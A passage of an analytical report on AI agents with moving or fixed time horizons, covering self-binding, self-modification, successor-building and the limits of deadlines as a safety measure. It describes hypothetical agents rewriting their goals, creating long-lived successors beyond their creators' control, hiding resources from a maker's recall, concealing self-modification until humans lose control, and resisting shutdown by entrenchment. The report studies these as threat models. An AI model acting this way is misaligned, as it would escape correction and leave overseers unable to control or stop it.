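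Their theorem assumes all weights are positive, so it does not strictly cover a window. But a direct calculation for *H* = 2 gives the same pattern. The naive agent always eats half of the remaining cake. Far from the last step, the sophisticated agent eats about 38% if *θ* = 2 and about 62% if *θ* = 1/2.

Part of whatever self 1 saves goes to step 3, which self 1 ignores. If self 1 strongly prefers even portions, it saves more to make up for this loss. If it cares less about evenness, the loss makes saving less worthwhile, so it eats more now.

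The direction of foresight's effect on saving does not depend on the weights. Groneck and colleagues point out that the later selves are sophisticated too, and that expecting foresight to make impatient people save more treats those selves as naive.

The result fails when income from work is uncertain or the agent cannot borrow freely. In the simple model, each self consumes a fixed share of what it inherits, so a predecessor cannot influence that share. Under either of these conditions, the share depends on how much the self inherits. Self 1 can then influence its successors' shares by leaving them more or less, but only a sophisticated agent does so.

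### Does foresight make the moving horizon disappear?

Strotz argued that a sophisticated planner should behave like an exponential discounter whose rate matches how quickly the planner's own weights are falling at the present moment. A window's weights are flat near the present, so the matching rate is zero. With 100 units to consume over 10 steps, this rule gives 10 units at each step, even if the window covers only two. In the game with logarithmic utility, however, the selves eat 50, then 25, then 12.5 and so on.

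The formula goes wrong because Strotz let each self control a very short stretch of time and divide a fixed amount of consumption within it. No self could consume more now and leave less for later, which is the choice the selves disagree about.

Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They study investors who always measure portfolio risk at a fixed horizon, such as one year ahead. An investor predicting tomorrow's decision would have to consider tomorrow's horizon, which lies one day beyond today's. Cohen and Elliott argue that the investor "may as well consider this more distant horizon directly". Repeating the argument extends the horizon into the distant future, so the moving-horizon problem "would essentially disappear". They therefore restrict their study to naive decisions.

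This argument fails for the growing prize. Suppose the last chance to take it comes at step 1,000. A sophisticated agent with *H* = 2 must reason back from step 1,000 to know what self 2 will do. It finds that self 2 will take the prize, so self 1 waits. If the last chance came at step 1,001, self 1 would take the prize immediately. The distant future therefore affects what self 1 does, as Cohen and Elliott's argument suggests.

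Foresight requires self 1 to predict further ahead, but it still gives that future no weight. An agent that cared about all 1,000 steps would take 1000/1001 at the end, while the sophisticated agent with *H* = 2 takes 2/3 at step 2.

The claim is more plausible for the investors Cohen and Elliott have in mind, who use a short horizon because long-term outcomes are so hard to predict. If such an investor could foresee the distant future, they would have no reason to keep the horizon short. Their horizon is a planning limit, whereas a receding-horizon agent doesn't care what happens beyond its window, even if it can predict it well.

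### Could the selves cooperate?

When each self does the best it can alone, the resulting equilibrium may leave all of them worse off than an agreement would. Caliendo and Findley (2015), in *Commitment and Welfare*, illustrate this with a tree that bears one piece of fruit at each step. The agent can eat the piece immediately or let it ripen until the next step. In one of their cases, ripe fruit is twice as good as unripe fruit, so the values can be set at 2 and 1. Each self gives the present a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0.4.

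Waiting is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the self that has to wait, so that self eats its fruit unripe. Yet it wants every later self to wait, because it weights all later steps equally. Sophisticated selves foresee that none of them will wait.

Suppose the tree bears fruit at steps 1 and 2, and the last ripe piece can be eaten at step 3. If nobody waits, the agent gets 1, 1 and 0, which self 1 values at 1.4. If everyone waits, it gets 0, 2 and 2, which self 1 values at 1.6. The later selves also prefer the patient plan. But with only one piece of fruit, self 1 would lose by waiting. Caliendo and Findley find a similar threshold in a cake-eating model. Once there are enough selves, all of them prefer the plan the agent would have committed to at the start. They note that this result fails if each self cares only about its own consumption.

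But preferring the patient plan doesn't mean the selves will carry it out. The psychiatrist George Ainslie described self-control as a kind of bargaining between a person's successive selves. Someone who gives in today has less reason to believe they will resist tomorrow, so today's choice also affects whether they resist later.

This can be modeled as a game with a threat that cooperation will collapse after one lapse. Suppose each self leaves its fruit to ripen if all earlier selves did, and otherwise eats it unripe. A self that waits loses 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on its own piece. By its own weights, it gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for each later self that keeps waiting as a result. So waiting is best if enough steps always lie ahead.

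This arrangement fails if the last step is known. The last self to choose has no later cooperation to lose, so it eats its fruit unripe. The self before it can't change that, so it does the same, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self back to step 1.

A receding-horizon agent faces a further obstacle. With *H* = 2, each self gives the next step its full weight, so it would let the fruit ripen for one step without any agreement. Suppose instead that the fruit takes two steps to ripen. If all the selves waited, the agent would get 2 instead of 1 at every step from step 3 onwards, and a long-horizon agent would accept the delay.

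Self 1, however, would give up its fruit and get nothing in return within its window. It also has no reason to fear a collapse of cooperation. If self 2 stopped waiting, it would eat its fruit at step 2, which is inside self 1's window, so self 1 would gain. The threat of collapse works only if a collapse would leave the present self worse off within its own window.

Cooperation can even make the agent more short-sighted, because each self wants its successor to eat more and doesn't care what the successor leaves behind. In the cake example with logarithmic utility and no end date, suppose the selves agree that each will eat two-thirds of what it inherits, and that after any departure they will all go back to eating half. Self 1 eats 2/3 and self 2 eats 2/9, so the product is 4/27, or about 0.148. A departing self can get at most 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125, so every self keeps the agreement. The cake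 then shrinks to a third of its size at each step instead of half.

Harsher threats can make the selves thriftier. Suppose each self must eat 30% of what is left, or only 10% if the previous self broke the rules. A self that keeps to 30% gets a product of 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063, while one that departs gets at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The punishing self also does better by eating its 10%, which gets it 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027, than by refusing, since it would then be punished in turn and get at most 0.025.

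This arrangement makes the cake last longer, as a long-horizon agent might wish. But self 1 can get 0.125 without it and only 0.063 with it, so it has no reason to start it.

No such threat could delay taking the growing prize beyond step 2. Self 1 can always secure 1/2 by taking it, and doing so ends the game, so the threat could not be carried out.

### The daily traders

A forum discussion of the proposal, mentioned earlier, for an AI that would earn as much money as possible for one day and then shut down raised the question of cooperation for AI systems. A commenter pointed out that the owner would probably start a new copy every morning. Each copy has a fixed deadline, but the series of copies resembles a receding-horizon agent with a window of one day.

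The commenter argued that such traders would come to help each other. Today's trader makes more money if yesterday's has set up a profitable position for it. So a trader that plans ten days ahead, expecting a new copy of itself each day, should earn more per day on average than one that plans only for today. The commenter concluded that even training on one-day returns alone would produce the trader that plans ahead.

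The opponent replied that today's trader gains nothing from helping tomorrow's. It can see what yesterday's trader set up, take the profit and leave nothing for its successor. Yesterday's trader has already shut down and cannot take the profit back.

Suppose setting up a position costs 1 today and brings 3 tomorrow. If all traders do this, each earns 3 − 1 = 2 more per day than if none does. But a trader that inherits a position and doesn't set one up earns 3. So each trader does better by being selfish, even though a line of cooperative traders does better than a line of selfish ones.

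The opponent's reasoning assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action with the best effects. Nothing today's trader does can change what yesterday's trader left, so it should keep its 1. The commenter accepted that cooperation is irrational on this theory but said it is rational on some "acausal" theories, which also take into account how an agent's choice is linked to the choices of similar agents.

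Whether the traders cooperate can depend on which acausal theory they follow. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. A trader that has not yet looked at its positions might reason that, if it cooperates, its predecessor probably did too. The button example in *Open Problems with Myopia* uses similar reasoning. Once the trader has looked, its own choice gives it no new evidence about its predecessor, so evidential decision theory also recommends keeping the 1. To continue cooperating, the trader would have to follow the policy it would have chosen before looking.

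The commenter added that the traders need not reason about cooperation, since a trader might be built to act this way. Training favours such a trader if it compares whole lines of traders, where the cooperative line wins 2 to 0, but not if it compares individual traders that inherit the same positions, where the selfish trader wins 3 to 2.

The opponent suggested that a trader could also do well in the second comparison by arranging its positions so that any successor that departed from its strategy would lose money. Such a trader would have found a way to bind its successors, so it would no longer depend on their willingness to cooperate.

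## Which successor would a receding-horizon agent build if it could bind it?

An agent that foresees conflict with its future selves but cannot bind them has to reconcile with them, as He and Zhou (2021) put it in *Who Are I*. An agent that can bind its successor can decide what that successor will want or be able to do, so it can look for the one that best serves its own window.

### A window that stops moving

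Suppose a receding-horizon agent can build any successor at step 1, and the successor takes over at step 2. Self 1 gives each reward from step 1 to step *H* a weight of 1. The successor can influence only the rewards from step 2 onwards, so self 1 ranks possible successors by the total reward they would collect from step 2 to step *H*.

Self 1 can do no better than to build a successor that follows the plan self 1 ranks highest for the remaining steps. A successor that gives steps 2 to *H* a weight of 1 and all later steps a weight of 0 ranks plans exactly as self 1 does, so in every environment it will choose that plan or one that self 1 considers equally good. This successor is a fixed-deadline agent that counts rewards up to step *H*, the end of self 1's window.

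This successor will not disagree with its own later selves. Lattimore and Hutter point out that any list of weights can produce a time-consistent agent if every later self is given the same list. This does not change how an exponential discounter behaves, but it stops a receding-horizon agent's window from moving.

A successor with a different horizon will lose reward that self 1 values in some environment. Suppose it gives step *H* + 1 a tenth of the weight it gives step *H*. It will give up a reward of 0.05 at step *H* to get a reward of 1 at step *H* + 1, and self 1 loses the 0.05. If its horizon ends one step too early, it will give up a reward of 1 at step *H* for a tiny reward at step *H* − 1.

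Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a related result for agents that can rewrite themselves. Their "realistic" agent foresees how changing itself will affect its later actions, and it judges those actions by its present utility function. Whatever policies it adopts, its later actions are as good by the original utility function as if it had never changed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar proof that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting.

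Both proofs assume weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step. Later selves then agree with the first one, so the agent can protect its goals by leaving its code alone. A receding-horizon agent that reasons in the same way has to change its code to protect its goals, because its current code will produce later selves with different weights.

This reasoning requires a sophisticated planner, since a naive one would give up nothing to bind its later selves. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar "ignorant" agent, which overlooks how self-modification would affect its later actions and so doesn't care whether it modifies itself.

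The agent must also judge its successor by its present weights. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. When it finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens, it does so and no longer needs to win.

### What binding is worth

A savings example, calculated for this report, shows how much the choice of successor can matter. An agent with *H* = 3 has 27 units to spend, earns no interest and gets logarithmic utility from what it spends at each step. It therefore ranks plans by the product of the three amounts spent in its window.

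Self 1 plans to spend 9, 9 and 9, for a product of 729. If it does not bind its successors, self 2 inherits 18 units, divides them among steps 2, 3 and 4, and spends 6. Self 3 inherits 12 and spends 4. The three selves therefore spend 9, 6 and 4, for a product of 216, and leave 8 units for steps that self 1 does not count. As in the cake example, foresight alone changes nothing, because a sophisticated self 1 that cannot bind its successors also spends 9.

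The table compares five successors that could take over the 18 units at step 2. The last column gives the total that would be just as good for self 1 if it were spread evenly over steps 1 to 3.

| Successor | Spends at steps 2 and 3 | Left after step 3 | Worth to self 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts step 2 only | 18, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts up to step 3 | 9, 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Counts up to step 4 | 6, 6 | 6 | 20.6 |
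| Counts up to step 10 | 2, 2 | 14 | 9.9 |
| Keeps a moving window of three steps | 6, 4 | 8 | 18 |

Of the five successors, the best for self 1 is the one with a fixed deadline at the end of self 1's window. A more patient successor can be worse for self 1 than an unbound one. The successor that counts up to step 10 saves so much that self 1 would rather keep its later selves, despite their disagreements.

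Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier model of an agent that can give up resources to make its preferences time-consistent. In this example, spending 18 units as 6, 6 and 6 also gives a product of 216, so self 1 would give up as much as 9 of its 27 units to bind its successors, even though those 9 units are lost to everyone.

The share of its units that self 1 would give up to bind its successor depends on the length of the window, *H*. Without binding, each self spends a fraction 1/*H* of what it inherits, so spending shrinks by the same factor at every step. With logarithmic utility, such a series is worth as much as spending its geometric mean at every step (6 for the series 9, 6, 4). Self 1 would therefore give up about 29% of its units if *H* = 2, a third if *H* = 3 and 38% if *H* = 10. The share approaches 39% as the window grows, and it is zero if *H* = 1.

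Binding must also last until the end of the window. Suppose self 1 can dictate what self 2 spends but not what self 3 spends. It makes self 2 spend 9, but self 3 inherits 9 and spends only 3. The product is 243 instead of 216, and self 1 would give up only about one unit for this power.

Self 1 wants its successors to use everything up by step 3 and finish, because any unit they save for step 4 is wasted from its point of view. People who bind themselves often want the reverse, and may use a locked account to make themselves save more.

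A receding-horizon agent would go further and borrow if it could. One forum commenter imagined a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. Two years later, the hedonist will still care about the next three years, and will worry about repayment. The first self therefore does best to take the loan and make sure its later selves enjoy themselves and don't worry about paying it back.

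### What happens after the window

Self 1 does not care what its successor does after step 3. The successor could shut down, carry on without any goal or go back to a moving window, and self 1 would value all three at 27 units. Even a tiny difference in value inside the window can therefore decide between them. If writing a shutdown instruction takes a little effort, self 1 will leave it out. If the successor needs fuel for step 4 that someone must buy at step 3, self 1 will prefer a successor that stops after step 3.

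The tie-breaking rule can also matter. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected value. Under that rule, a receding-horizon agent would replace its moving window for steps 2 to *H* and leave the rest of its program alone, so the moving window would return at step *H* + 1. If that later self could also bind, it would set a new deadline *H* steps long. The agent would then live in blocks of *H* steps, using up whatever it had in each block. Everitt and colleagues allow ties to be broken either way, so the agent might equally erase the moving window permanently.

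Self 1 is no longer indifferent if other agents can read the successor's code. A lender might lend more at step 1 if the successor will want to repay from its income at step 4. Self 1 would then build a successor that still cares about its debts after step 3, because it could then borrow more to spend before step 3. Miller and Yampolskiy, drawing on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, make a similar point about blackmail. An AI vulnerable to blackmail might gain by visibly changing itself to dislike giving in.

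### Who binds first

Self 2 has a different deadline from self 1. If self 1 has left it free and it inherits 18 units, self 2 would like to spend 6 at each of steps 2, 3 and 4 and then finish. If it can bind its successor, it will build one with a deadline one step later than self 1 would have chosen.

The deadline therefore depends on when the agent can first bind its successor. If this happens at step *k*, the last counted step is *k* + *H* − 1. An AI with a five-year window that learns to rewrite itself in year 10 would fix its deadline at the end of year 14. If it had learned in year 3, the deadline would have been the end of year 7.

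If self 2 is the first to bind, the agent spends 9, 6, 6 and 6. Self 1 still gains from this, because that spending is worth as much to it as 20.6 units spread evenly, compared with 18 if nobody binds. So a self 1 that expects self 2 to bind would give up at most 6.4 units to bind first, instead of the 9 it would give up if it expected no later self to bind. If self 3 is the first to bind, the agent spends 9, 6, 4, 4 and 4, and self 1 is no better off than if nobody binds.

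Whether self 2 resists depends on how self 1 binds it. If self 1 has changed self 2's weights, self 2 wants to finish at step 3 and has no reason to undo the change. If self 1 has only locked the units into a release schedule of 9 and 9, self 2 still has a moving window and dislikes the schedule, which leaves it nothing to spend at step 4. With logarithmic utility, that is infinitely bad, so self 2 would accept almost any other loss to escape.

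Square-root utility gives a less extreme result. Self 2 values the schedule of 9, 9 and 0 at 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, and it could get the same value from 12 units by spending 4 at each of the three steps. It would therefore give up as many as 6 of its 18 units to replace the lock with a binding plan of its own, so the lock will not hold if breaking it takes fewer than 6 units.

Building a separate agent creates the same difficulty. Suppose self 1 hands 18 units to a new fixed-deadline agent but keeps running. Self 2 will still have a moving window and may try to take back some of the units to save for step 4. So besides building the new agent, self 1 must either switch itself off or bind its later self.

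### Which stable form is closest?

Armstrong raised the general question in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a forum post. He started from a result he called almost a theorem, that an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function will not want to modify itself or build successors with other goals. He listed several caveats, including that no other agent cares about the maximiser's internal structure. The lender in the example above breaks this condition.

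Armstrong considered the converse somewhat stronger. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is under pressure to turn itself into one that behaves as if it did. Otherwise it risks a money pump, a series of trades that loses it resources for no gain, such as paying to swap one option for another and then paying to swap back.

A receding-horizon agent does not fit neatly into either half. As V_V pointed out to Armstrong, the underlying theory concerns single decisions, and an agent with a moving window maximises expected utility at every instant. Taken literally, the near-theorem would therefore make this agent stable, but the agent is unstable because each of its selves maximises a different utility function. The near-theorem holds only if all the selves share the same utility function.

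In a forum debate about discounting, one participant asked why a money pump should count as evidence of irrationality if the trader profits from a series of different agents. The reply was that a discounter who knows itself can predict these losses, which will continue until it modifies itself. The self that foresees the loss therefore has a reason to modify its successors, and it will do so to suit its own weights.

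V_V doubted that natural selection would add any pressure, since an AI has no incentive to maximise its evolutionary fitness unless someone programs it to.

Armstrong wanted to ask "what kind of stable design would that agent converge to?" instead of just calling a design unstable. He expected the answer to depend on the agent's limits, including its time horizon, but did not work out the case of a moving window. He described two ways an idealised agent might respond to the pressure, and they lead to different results for a receding-horizon agent.

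In the first, the agent makes a single "ultra choice" among all possible decision algorithms by comparing their expected consequences. If self 1 makes this choice with its present weights, it picks an algorithm that acts as a fixed-deadline agent up to step *H*. In the second, an "unlosing" agent keeps its preferences, remembers its past decisions, and departs from its preferences only when they would make it lose out through inconsistent choices. It would refuse to pay for swapping back, but it would go on saving with a moving window, because spending 9, 6 and 4 involves no such loss.

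The word "closest" is ambiguous too. As with the cake, an exponential discounter can match the unbound agent's spending exactly, here with weights that shrink by a third per step. If "closest" means closest in behaviour, the answer is this discounter, but if it means the successor the agent would choose, the answer is the fixed-deadline agent, which self 1 values at 27 units instead of 18.

Armstrong considered a similar choice for people in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*. His model human has a long-term and a short-term source of reward, and discounts the short-term one much faster with delay. This discounting restarts at each turn, so nearby temptations keep disrupting long-term plans.

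Armstrong objected to the obvious remedy, freezing the weights as they are now, because the short-term rewards would soon count for almost nothing. If the long-term reward's weight shrinks by 10% per turn and the short-term reward's by 50%, the long-term reward counts about 350 times as much as the short-term one after ten turns. He suggested instead choosing a new, consistent reward that reproduces how the person typically lives, including their indulgences. For the saver, the exponential discounter is a solution of this kind.

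A commenter replied that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent that designs a new agent now should give it its own current goals. This argument for the fixed-deadline successor holds for an agent whose present weights express everything it wants. The person in Armstrong's model may also want to remain someone with roughly the same pleasures, and the weights at a single moment leave that out. Freezing a window would be even harsher than the effect Armstrong objected to, because rewards after step *H* would get no weight at all. Every later self would have minded this, though Self 1 does not.

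### Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI will want to change its later preferences if they are inconsistent with its present ones. They reason that it cannot approve of those later preferences, because if it did, it would already hold them. Their example uses hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + *t*) on a reward *t* days away.

On Monday, the agent prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday, worth 10, to a reward of 16 on Tuesday, worth 8. On Tuesday, it prefers the 16 because the 30 is then worth only 15. To prevent this reversal, the agent changes its weights to 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *t* is the delay until the reward and *m* is the time since the modification. On Tuesday *m* is 1, so the two rewards are again worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

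The same method gives a receding-horizon agent a fixed deadline. The agent initially counts a reward if its delay *t* is less than *H*. Adding the elapsed time *m* to the delay changes the rule to *t* + *m* < *H*, so the agent counts one step fewer each time a step passes. With *H* = 3, it counts two steps after one step has passed, one after two and none after three.

The change makes the hyperbolic agent more patient over time, while the receding-horizon agent's horizon shrinks to zero. Nine days after the change, the hyperbolic agent gives a reward today a weight of 1/10 and a reward tomorrow a weight of 1/11, so it will hardly mind waiting a day.

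Miller and Yampolskiy also consider that an AGI might not modify itself because its creators have prevented it or because it dislikes being modified. A receding-horizon agent would treat this dislike as another drawback of modification. In the savings example, it would accept any drawback worth less than 9 units.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the AGI might also prefer to bind its future self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information, so that it decides to trust the wishes of its more capable predecessor. They note that this works badly if the future self faces more situations than its predecessor can give instructions for.

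It would be easier for a receding-horizon agent to exchange its units for vouchers that expire after step 3. Its later selves could then do nothing to affect step 4, so they would spend 9 vouchers at step 2 and 9 at step 3 without being any less intelligent. They could also adapt to unexpected changes. If 6 more vouchers arrived at step 2, self 2 would divide all 24 evenly between steps 2 and 3, whereas a fixed instruction to spend 9 and 9 would leave the extra 6 unused.

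An AGI might also delay modifying itself to hide that ability until humans no longer control it. Or it might be too busy to modify itself, because the universe is expanding and every nanosecond of delay puts some resources permanently out of reach. The second reason matters little to an agent with a short window, which ignores almost everything it could do with distant galaxies.

A receding-horizon agent that delays loses control of the deadline as well as time, because the self that finally makes the change will set its own deadline, not the one the present self wanted. If the present self has to wait past the end of its window for a safe moment, it gains nothing from waiting.

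The last complication is relativity, because a deadline is measured by a clock and moving clocks run slow. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a copy of itself to another solar system. Suppose both copies count rewards for ten years by their own clocks, and the traveller moves at 80% of the speed of light for ten years as measured at home. It ages only six years, so when it returns, the copy at home has reached its deadline and the traveller has four years left.

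Elsewhere Miller and Yampolskiy observe that an agent that can borrow and lend at a given interest rate will discount money exponentially. Such an agent still needs binding, because the observation concerns only when it receives money. The saver with 27 units can move them between steps at an interest rate of zero, so it does not care whether it receives a unit at step 1 or step 2, but its selves still disagree about when to spend the unit.

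### Would the AI cure itself of short-sightedness?

A forum commenter on the earlier proposal to give an AI a short half-life of utility predicted that any competent AI would see the limit as an obstacle to its goals and work to remove it. The proposer disagreed, arguing that an AI that cares about results now will not make itself more patient, because it would then get fewer results now. On this view, the AI will alter itself only if the relative weights it gives two future times change as those times approach, and then only to make its future self agree with its present one.

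The savings example supports the proposer. A receding-horizon agent would give up as much as a third of its units to alter itself, but not in order to look further ahead. Without the change, it would always care about the next three steps, whereas the successor it wants to build would care about two more steps and then about nothing. The change stops the window from moving but doesn't lengthen it, so self-modification would not make this short-sighted agent far-sighted.

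But the agent will alter itself only if its later selves would otherwise act against its current goals, and selves with different goals need not do that. Suppose a program writes one news story at each step, and nothing it does for one story affects the next. Self 2 counts a story that self 1 ignores, but each self wants to write its current story as well as possible, so the agent gains nothing by binding its later selves.

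The conflict arises only if the agent can carry something from one step to another, such as savings. Suppose that 24 of the agent's 27 units arrive as rations of 8 at each of the first three steps and spoil unless used at once. The agent can store only the other 3. Self 1 could spend those 3 immediately, so that the agent uses 11, 8 and 8 units over the three steps. Self 1 values this as much as 26.7 units spread evenly, so it would give up at most 0.3 of a unit to bind its successors, compared with 9 when it can store everything.

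Later selves might also follow self 1's plan voluntarily. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that asks whether it would exist if it were not the kind of agent that defers to its past selves. If it concludes that deferring makes its existence more likely, it may choose to defer, especially if deferring partially means giving up little. In the savings example, self 1 might create self 2 only if it predicts that self 2 will spend 9 units instead of 6. A self 2 that reasons this way might spend the 9 even though nothing forces it to.

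This depends on the decision theory self 2 follows. Under causal decision theory, self 2 already exists when it makes its choice, and spending 6 cannot change that. Self 1 could rely on deference only if it knew how its successor reasons. If self 1 can choose how its successor reasons, it can also give the successor a deadline.

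## Which successor would a fixed-deadline agent build?

A fixed-deadline agent already has the deadline that a receding-horizon agent would want to give its successor. With the same 27 units and a deadline at the end of step 3, its first self would not give up any units to bind its later selves, because they would each spend 9 units anyway.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds in every environment their model allows. They compare three ways of acting: committing to one self's best plan, letting each later self follow its own best plan, and playing a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the weights are time-consistent, every self values all three equally. Binding later selves can only replace the second or third with the first, so the agent gains nothing by it. Self 2 may choose a different plan from the one self 1 intended, but only if both selves value the two equally.

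The result assumes that later selves know the environment and choose actions as well as the first self does. An agent that expects a fault to damage its judgement tomorrow might gain by committing today to a plan for tomorrow. An agent might also gain from a visible commitment if other agents respond to it, as the lender did in the earlier example. Neither gain comes from the agent's horizon, since an agent that counted every future step could gain in the same ways.

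### Helpers that pay off in time

The agent may still want a successor that is faster or more skilled, or several copies that work side by side. Building one is useful only if the extra work it does before the deadline makes up for the time spent building it. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and can build a replacement that works twice as fast. If building takes two minutes, the replacement folds as much in the remaining eight minutes as the robot would in sixteen. If building takes six minutes, the replacement folds only as much in the remaining four as the robot would in eight, so the robot should have folded the laundry itself.

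With ten minutes left, the robot breaks even if it spends five minutes building a replacement that is twice as fast, or nine minutes building one that is ten times as fast. It therefore has less reason to build anything as the deadline approaches. A receding-horizon robot always has another ten minutes to make up the time spent building.

The laundry robot comes from a forum post about AI agents with time limits, which applies similar reasoning to self-protection. If the robot could secure itself against interruption in two minutes, doing so would use a fifth of its time, so it would do it only if it saw more than a 20% chance that someone would switch it off early. The robot has no reason to start taking over the world if that needs at least a day.

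### What a longer horizon costs

Suppose the fixed-deadline agent hands all 27 units to a successor at step 1, and the successor plans over nine steps. With logarithmic utility, the successor spreads the units evenly, so it spends 3 at each of the three steps up to the agent's deadline, while the agent wants it to spend 9. The other 18 units go to steps that the agent does not count. The successor would need 81 units to spend 9 at each of its nine steps and so serve the agent as well as a successor with the agent's own deadline does with 27.

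| Successor plans over | Spends at each step | Units it needs to spend 9 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 9 | 27 |
| 4 steps | 6.75 | 36 |
| 9 steps | 3 | 81 |
| 30 steps | 0.9 | 270 |

A longer horizon is therefore a disadvantage, which the successor's other abilities must outweigh. Suppose the only skilled successor available can immediately turn 27 units into 81, but plans over nine steps. The maker is indifferent between using it and spending the 27 units itself. If the maker could give this successor the maker's own deadline, the successor would spend 27 units at each of the three steps. The maker would give up as many as 54 of the 81 units to make that change.

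A commenter on the forum post claimed that a time-limited agent has "no reason not to create an agent that isn't time bounded". The savings example gives a reason, but only where the successor can save something for later. If the maker's task can use only 20 of the 27 units, the maker doesn't mind a successor that does the task first and then puts the other 7 into a project lasting centuries. The maker will build that successor if doing so uses even slightly fewer resources than building one that stops.

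The maker could also keep some control over a successor with the wrong horizon. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on AI agents that accept correction, predicts that advanced agents will, in most situations, build only sub-agents they can still control, even if the controls use extra resources. It argues that an agent does better with sub-agents it can easily stop and redirect.

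In the savings example, the skilled successor has 81 units and spends 9 of them at step 1. If the maker can then take back the other 72, it spends 36 at step 2 and 36 at step 3. The maker values this as much as 68 units spread evenly over the three steps, compared with 27 if it has no control. It would give up almost 49 of the 81 units to be able to take back what the successor has left after step 1. But the successor also cares about six later steps that the maker ignores, so it has a reason to hide the units before the maker can take them.

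This incentive also ends with the maker's deadline. After step 3 the maker has no reason to use its controls or pass them on, so a successor that is still running may have nobody to stop it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* suggests that society make sure components with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest, so that agents would use them to save money, whatever their goals. The same could work for components with a built-in expiry date.

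Another commenter pointed out that the laundry robot might also create a long-lived "child AI" to gather resources, and promise those resources to someone who can help with the folding now. The robot gives everything after its deadline a weight of zero, so it would trade any amount of later resources for one more folded shirt. A third commenter suggested that the buyer need not have a long horizon either, because a series of short-lived agents with overlapping deadlines could pass the promise along. The post's author accepted that a time limit does nothing to prevent such trades.

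### Noon on Friday or 24 hours

People can state a deadline as a date ("until noon on Friday") or as a length of time from start-up ("for 24 hours"). For an agent that starts at noon on Thursday, both give the same deadline. If the agent copies itself, the copy starts later, so the 24-hour rule gives it a later deadline.

Suppose the agent runs on the 24-hour rule and makes an exact copy of itself after 20 hours, at 8 a.m. on Friday. The copy's deadline is 8 a.m. on Saturday. If every copy does the same, the deadline moves 20 hours later with each generation, and the current member always has between 4 and 24 hours left. No member changes what it values, but the line of copies keeps postponing its end, as a receding-horizon agent does.

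The similarity can be exact. Suppose each agent counts three steps from start-up, the first starts with 27 units, and each copy inherits whatever is left. The maker's valuation depends on how often a new copy takes over.

| New copy takes over | Spending from step 1 | Worth to the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 9, 6, 4, 2.7, … | 18 |
| At every second step | 9, 9, 3, 3, 1, 1, … | 18.7 |
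| At every third step | 9, 9, 9, then nothing | 27 |

The conflict between an agent and its successor comes from the overlap in their lifetimes. If a new copy takes over at every step, the line of copies spends exactly what the unbound receding-horizon agent spent with *H* = 3. If a copy takes over only when its predecessor reaches its deadline, the two have nothing left to disagree about.

The maker judges the copy by the maker's own weights, so it prefers a copy with a dated deadline. It can look up when it started, add 24 hours and write "noon on Friday" into the copy. If it plans to make only one copy, which takes over at step 2, the inherited rule has the same effect as letting self 2 bind first in the earlier example. The maker would therefore again give up as many as 6.4 of its 27 units to write in the date.

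A fixed date also works better than a count of processing steps when the successor is faster than its maker. If the rule counts steps, a successor that runs ten times as fast would reach a limit meant to last 24 hours after 2.4 hours. It would use up all its resources by then, and the maker would lose most of the day it had planned for.

Makers may still give their successors the start-up rule because that is easier. One forum commenter noted that copying an AI system exactly only requires copying a long list of parameters, whereas changing its goals without losing its abilities would probably take a new round of training. The maker would then have the same trouble getting its successor to want the right thing as people have with AI systems. If the copy has a short job and nothing to save, a wrong deadline does the maker little harm, so it has no reason to take that trouble.

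Human operators have another reason to choose the start-up rule. If someone restores a dated agent from a backup on Saturday, it gives every reward a weight of zero, so it is useless. An agent with the 24-hour rule can work for another day. The daily traders described earlier were a succession of such agents, although their owner started each copy.

### An agent that only estimates the time

A broken clock can turn a fixed-deadline agent into a receding-horizon agent. Suppose the clock is stuck at step 1. Each self then believes that three steps remain, so the agent spends 9, 6 and 4. Its first self would give up as many as 9 units to repair the clock.

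An agent may also simply be unsure of its deadline. Suppose it is sure that steps 1 to 3 count but thinks there is a 1% chance that step 4 counts too. It weights step 4 at 0.01 and saves about 0.09 of its 27 units for that step. If the chance is 50%, it saves about 3.9. This uncertainty doesn't create a conflict between the agent and its later selves, as long as they all learn correctly from the evidence, because they still want the same thing.

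A 1% doubt about the time hardly matters before the deadline, but it can determine everything the agent does afterwards. Every reward and cost then has a weight of 0.01, so the agent ranks its plans as before and works just as hard. One commenter on the forum post concluded that agents with any uncertainty about the time will carry on in case their clocks are wrong.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, discuss a similar problem, which they call entrenchment. An agent that has made the thousand paperclips it wanted may go on making more, because it can't rule out that it miscounted. They suggest that goals with a date, such as making a thousand paperclips before 2024, may be particularly immune, although an agent that is uncertain about the time might still entrench. Their account of entrenchment assumes that the agent gives some probability to every possible event, so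 it can never be certain that 2024 has begun, and the immunity is never complete.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a reference page on AI alignment, describes a magic broomstick that has to fill a cauldron before 1 p.m. Its cameras might be faulty, so it can't be certain the cauldron is full, and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Arbital proposes a broomstick that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success and then does no more. A similar threshold would let an agent ignore a 1% chance that its deadline has not passed, but it would not limit the agent's side effects. The page notes that the broomstick could still destroy the world after 1 p.m.

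### Would the agent tamper with its clock?

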